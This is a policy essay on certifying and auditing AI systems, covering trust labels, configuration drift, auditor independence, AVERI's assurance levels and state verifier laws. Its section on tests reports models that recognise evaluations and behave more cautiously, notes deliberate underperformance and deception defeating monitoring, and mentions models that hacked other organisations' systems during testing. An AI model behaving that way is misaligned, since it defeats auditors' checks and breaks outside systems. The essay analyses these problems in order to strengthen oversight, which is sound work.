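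*Closing the AI Trust Gap*, a July 2026 paper by Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues for the Digital Trust Council, compares ten ways of governing AI, from international principles to company toolkits. It rates each as strong, partial or none on dimensions that include the following three.

| Instrument | Impact | Assurance | Market signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Partial | Partial | None |
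| ISO/IEC 42001 | None | Strong | None |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| Digital Trust Label | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| Companies' own toolkits | Partial | None | None |

None of the ten schemes was rated "strong" for impact, and only the Digital Trust Label was rated "strong" for its signal to the market. Papakonstantinou and colleagues conclude that existing schemes check processes well but give buyers little they can use to compare products, and that none requires evidence that an AI system benefits anyone.

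The low score for ISO/IEC 42001 is hard to reconcile with CEPA's description of the same certificate as AI's "first global trust mark". The two judgments may concern different buyers. A company's purchasing department may well ask for an ISO certificate, while a member of the public has probably never heard of it. The result also depends on the selection, since Papakonstantinou and colleagues chose one example from each category and included neither AIUC-1 nor UL 3115. Including AIUC-1, which vendors advertise eagerly to business customers, might have made the shortage of signals in the market look smaller, though it would not have supplied evidence of benefit.

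The Council also has an interest in the outcome. It proposes a new, tiered certification, and in its comparison no existing scheme combines the features of the proposed one. Papakonstantinou and colleagues chose the dimensions and scored the schemes themselves. They say they endorse no specific scheme, and they published their scoring reasons in an annex, so others can redo the ratings.

Part of the proposal follows LEED, a rating system for green buildings. Owners collect credits across several categories and can make up for a weak category with strong ones, as companies could under B Lab's old points system. The Council's version would include a minimum standard on risk, which would need to be strict. Otherwise, an AI tutor that improves children's grades could earn a high tier despite leaking their records.

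It would be useful to check periodically whether different certifiers reach the same verdict. For ISO/IEC 42001, accreditors could send two certifiers to the same company without telling either about the other. With AIUC-1 and UL 3115, only the scheme's owner issues certificates, so an outside laboratory would have to repeat the tests on the same version of the product.

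## Could a label vouch for the oversight of the most capable AI systems?

UL had four advantages that would be harder to secure for a body labelling frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the systems built on them. A product such as a fire extinguisher stayed much the same after it left the factory, so an outside laboratory could usually repeat a test on the same version. The extinguisher couldn't detect a test and behave differently. If it failed, an investigator could look for the label on it. UL also had so many clients that it could risk offending any one of them.

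### What exactly would the label cover?

A developer can change what customers get without changing the model itself, for example by giving it a new tool, loosening a filter or rewriting its hidden instructions. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this configuration drift and warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks.

Suppose a developer has a 20% chance each month of changing its product enough to make its certificate out of date. The chance that the certificate is still accurate would be about 50% three months after an audit and about 7% after a year. Quarterly retests like AIUC-1's therefore help a lot, but in this example about half the certificates would be out of date by the next test.

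Brundage and colleagues suggest checking each part of a company as often as it changes. Auditors might review its safety culture once a year, examine each major release, and use software to monitor the public service constantly for changes. A certificate would list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them no longer held. One early tool, stampr-AI, checks from outside whether a model's "fingerprint" has changed, much as UL compares labelled goods with the approved sample. But a changed fingerprint doesn't show whether the model has become more dangerous, and auditors haven't agreed on how big a change should trigger a new audit.

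A label's value also depends on which model was tested. A developer may have a well-guarded public chatbot, a version with fewer safeguards for a particular customer and a more capable model that only its staff use. A certificate for the chatbot could be accurate and still give a false impression of the company. If thieves copy the certified model's weights, they can run it without the safeguards that the auditor approved.

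A product label would not have covered the incidents of summer 2026 either, when models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked into other organisations' systems during testing (Taylor, *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, 2026). Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company. This brings back the weakness of ISO certificates, which can approve a company's procedures without testing its products. *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps* (Schwartz Reisman Institute, 2024) reports that a group of certification experts had already recommended joint certificates, covering both the management system and the product, to avoid this problem.

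### Tests that a model can recognise

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. Researchers noticed because they measured the exhaust on the road. AI models may also recognise tests and behave differently during them, without anyone having programmed them to.

In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that when the user seemed to work for an AI company, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical. The effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko,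 "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

A small average effect can still matter a lot for rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous on 1 in 1,000 ordinary tasks and an auditor sets it 3,000. The auditor has only a 5% chance of seeing no failures, so a clean result would be good evidence of safety. If the model recognises 80% of the tasks as tests and behaves perfectly on those, the chance of a clean result rises to 55%, and the auditor learns very little from getting one. (These figures are illustrative, and the Transluce study did not measure anything this extreme.)

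Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being audited. This is the equivalent of measuring a car's exhaust on the road. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real conversations don't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, because Chiodo is addressing models that behave differently under audit and Steinhardt is addressing problems that haven't happened yet.

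Sampling real use works for everyday failures because they happen often enough to show up. It is a poor way to find out whether a model would help someone build a weapon, because the first example in real use could be a disaster. For those risks, auditors will probably have to look inside the model for signs that it is deliberately underperforming, which requires much more access than most auditors get.

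### Who would get the blame?

A certifier that carelessly approves an AI system has little to fear if nobody can trace the resulting harm to that approval. Brundage and colleagues note that attackers have split harmful projects into innocent-looking pieces and spread them across several accounts. An investigator would have to work out which company's model had helped, whether its safeguards had failed, and whether the certifier should have noticed.

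The public often doesn't know who did the checking either. System cards, the documents that developers publish about new models, sometimes omit the names of outside evaluators, and the contracts with those evaluators are usually confidential.

Cautious wording also protects the certifier. Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for a basic audit is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. That statement would still be true if a criminal used the system for such an attack a month later. An audit report should state limits like these, but a logo has no room for them, so the people relying on the logo may never see them.

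A modest remedy is to have the lead auditor sign the findings by name, which Brundage and colleagues say has improved results in financial auditing. They also propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, because a small firm might otherwise refuse to examine the riskiest systems. This protection would need narrow limits, since it also reduces the consequences auditors face for carelessness.

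### Six possible clients

Six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

Accounting rules often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. A firm that audited all six companies for equal fees and had no other income would get about 17% from each. If it audited only one, for $1 million, it would need about $5.7 million of other income to keep that client at 15% of its total, or $9 million to keep it at 10%. A big accounting firm could manage that easily, but the specialists in dangerous AI capabilities mostly work elsewhere. Brundage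 and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred of these specialists work full-time worldwide, and suggest that AI may need a higher limit.

Refusing fees doesn't solve the problem, because an evaluator also needs access to a developer's next model. Developers grant that access voluntarily, so an evaluator who publishes an embarrassing finding may worry about losing it.

People also move between the checkers and the companies they check. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to implementing California's AI safety law, notes that one member of its writing group now works at Anthropic and one of its advisers at OpenAI. This shows how hard it would be to staff an audit with experts who have no ties to the industry, though it doesn't mean that their work was biased.

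Dario Amodei has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Chiodo agrees that auditors need to talk to staff, since a million documents can be as useless as none. But he told Krywko that auditors who get a desk and join the Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The factory studies give some support to this concern, because auditors who had visited a supplier before reported fewer violations.

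Amodei would let the evaluators publish their findings. He says Anthropic could remove sensitive material, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Edwards still expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial. An outsider who has read the full report could at least say whether the redactions were reasonable, as METR has already done for one developer's safety document.

### Europe waits for its standards

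The EU's AI Act relies on open standards to spell out its general duties. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) points out that such a law may require a fairness assessment without specifying the methods or benchmarks. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are supposed to fill this gap with harmonised standards. Following these standards counts as a way of meeting the law once the Commission lists them in the EU's Official Journal. A provider whose system meets the Act's requirements puts the CE marking on it.

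The CE marking is the provider's own declaration, usually made without an outside certifier. Providers of most high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, assess their own systems, although Fortune (2026) described the Act's conformity assessment as external. Outside bodies are involved mainly in some biometric systems and in products that already need their approval, such as many medical devices. Frontier models themselves don't carry the marking. Their developers have separate duties, which they can meet by following the EU's Code of Practice. Brundage and colleagues say the Code requires independent evaluation, at least where a developer can find qualified assessors.

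In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that date and later adopted special measures to deliver the main ones by the last quarter of 2026. The Act's main high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI inside regulated products, it proposed moving the date from August 2027 to August 2028.

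AIUC has probably revised its criteria about five times since launching them in July 2025. Comparing its pace with that of the EU's standards committees favours AIUC, because a company that dislikes AIUC-1 can ignore it. A harmonised standard shifts the burden onto the regulator, so a mistake in it could protect unsafe systems across the EU, and it is reasonable to take more care over it. But because the rules were tied to the standards, the committees' delay threatened to delay the law as well. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a collection of more than 1,400 AI-related standards, but the EU lacked a set that matched its own legal requirements.

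Taylor, who set up the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wants public, standardised testing tools built where AI development is happening. Software tools could change faster than a standard written by a committee. But a developer can train a model on a public test, much as a student can memorise a leaked exam. In biology, publishing the questions and answers may also be dangerous. The requirements and grading rules of a frontier AI standard could therefore be public, but some of its tests would have to stay secret, and outsiders would need to trust whoever held them.

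### Who would own the criteria, and who would pay?

There are three main proposals for checking frontier developers. In two of them, the developer would normally choose and pay its checker.

| Proposal | Who owns the criteria | Who chooses the checker | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVERI's assurance levels | An oversight body, with government approval | Not settled | Not settled, but never the developer at the third level |
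| Reviews of compliance with safety frameworks | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Licensed verification organisations | The state sets goals, and verifiers help to choose the methods | Typically the developer, from a list of licensed bodies | Typically the developer |

#### AVERI's assurance levels

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, launched the non-profit institute AVERI in January 2026, and it published *Frontier AI Auditing* at the same time. The paper's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much an auditor has been able to verify. The dates below were rough estimates, and the later ones assumed heavy investment.

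| Level | Length | What the auditor examines | What it could still miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | One system, through its normal interface, with some internal documents | Deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months | Several systems, test logs, staff interviews and models without safeguards | Hidden projects and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
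| AAL-3 | Several years | All models and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Deception that defeats the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything, including hardware, with surprise inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-2 audits of all six companies in the accord might therefore cost around $6 million, a trivial sum for companies of that size. The shortage of qualified people is a bigger obstacle than cost.

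The levels could easily mislead customers if they became a label. They measure the auditor's confidence in its verdict, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are terrible. A customer who saw "AAL-3" on a website would probably read it as a high safety grade. A usable label would have to show the verdict as well as the level.

A new non-profit would oversee the auditors, on the model of the board that oversees auditors of American listed companies. It would inspect audits, withdraw credentials and set standards, which would need final approval from the government. Brundage and colleagues admit that financial auditing has struggled with conflicts of interest even after the reforms that created that board.

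They leave open who should pay auditors below AAL-3. They mention insurers, a fund run by regulators and an industry levy as possible sources, and want progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. The six companies are due to hire their own auditors by the same date. After that, it may be harder to persuade companies to give up choosing their auditors.

The Decoder lists the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) and employees of leading AI companies among AVERI's donors. Staff of AIUC and UL Solutions, which both sell AI certificates, also co-wrote the paper. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says the institute isn't trying to become the auditor itself, though it plans some pilot audits.

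Outside review of AI safety work has had a few early trials. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. Outsiders also commented on OpenAI's safety work for gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights. British and American government testers found safety problems in models, which the developers fixed before release. This is evidence that outside testing can change a product, but the developers took part voluntarily, so it doesn't show much about what would happen with a reluctant one.

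#### Checking a company against its own policy

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), by Homewood and colleagues, makes the narrower proposal that an outsider check whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. Anthropic and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, had already promised to commission such reviews.

A review like this could catch decoupling. If a framework requires tests before each release, the reviewer can ask for the results and the dates. But Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance with a framework from its adequacy, meaning whether it is good enough to control the risks. A developer could pass a compliance review by lowering its own requirements. After Anthropic removed its unconditional promise to pause, for example, a reviewer using the new text would have had no violation to report.

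The reviews would be more useful where the law already requires companies to follow their frameworks, as California's SB 53 does. *Trust but Verify* describes California's approach as letting companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. A regulator could commission the reviews itself, using the same method, so that developers would not choose their own reviewers.

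#### Licensing the verifiers

The third proposal would have governments license independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Fathom, the advocacy group behind the idea, explains in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that governments would set the safety outcomes and competing expert bodies would check whether AI systems achieve them.

California's legislature passed a version, SB 813, on 30 August 2026 and sent it to the governor, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. A summary of the bill on CalMatters gives a state agency until January 2028 to act on choosing and regulating the verifiers. To qualify, a verifier must show expertise in assessing AI risks and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. The agency would also convene working groups on standards.

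Other states have done less or chosen different approaches. According to Fathom (2026), Virginia enacted a law in April 2026 that only orders a study of the idea. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot in which verifiers would check products against standards set by the state. Under the Ohio Legislature's *H. B. No. 628*, as introduced, the attorney general would license the verifiers. Developers could face several state licensing systems at once and might prefer the easiest.

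Fathom's representative compared the model to Underwriters Laboratories at a legislative hearing summarised by Citizen Portal. OSHA's programme for recognising laboratories is a closer match because it also lets approved bodies compete, but its laboratories test against common published standards. If each AI verifier used its own metrics, developers could look for an easy test as well as a lenient tester. Connecticut's design partly avoids this problem by having the state set the standards.

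The same hearing covered a draft provision that would give developers who complete verification a rebuttable presumption in court, which the other side would have to disprove. This would encourage developers to take part, but it would also make lenient verifiers more attractive, because a weak certificate could provide the same legal advantage as a strict one. A state would need a way to identify lenient verifiers before offering that protection.

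A draft federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would also use state-licensed verifiers. According to the software company Airia, the verifiers would audit a model only after its training and release. That would be too late to prevent incidents like those of summer 2026, when models still being tested by their developers broke into other organisations' systems.
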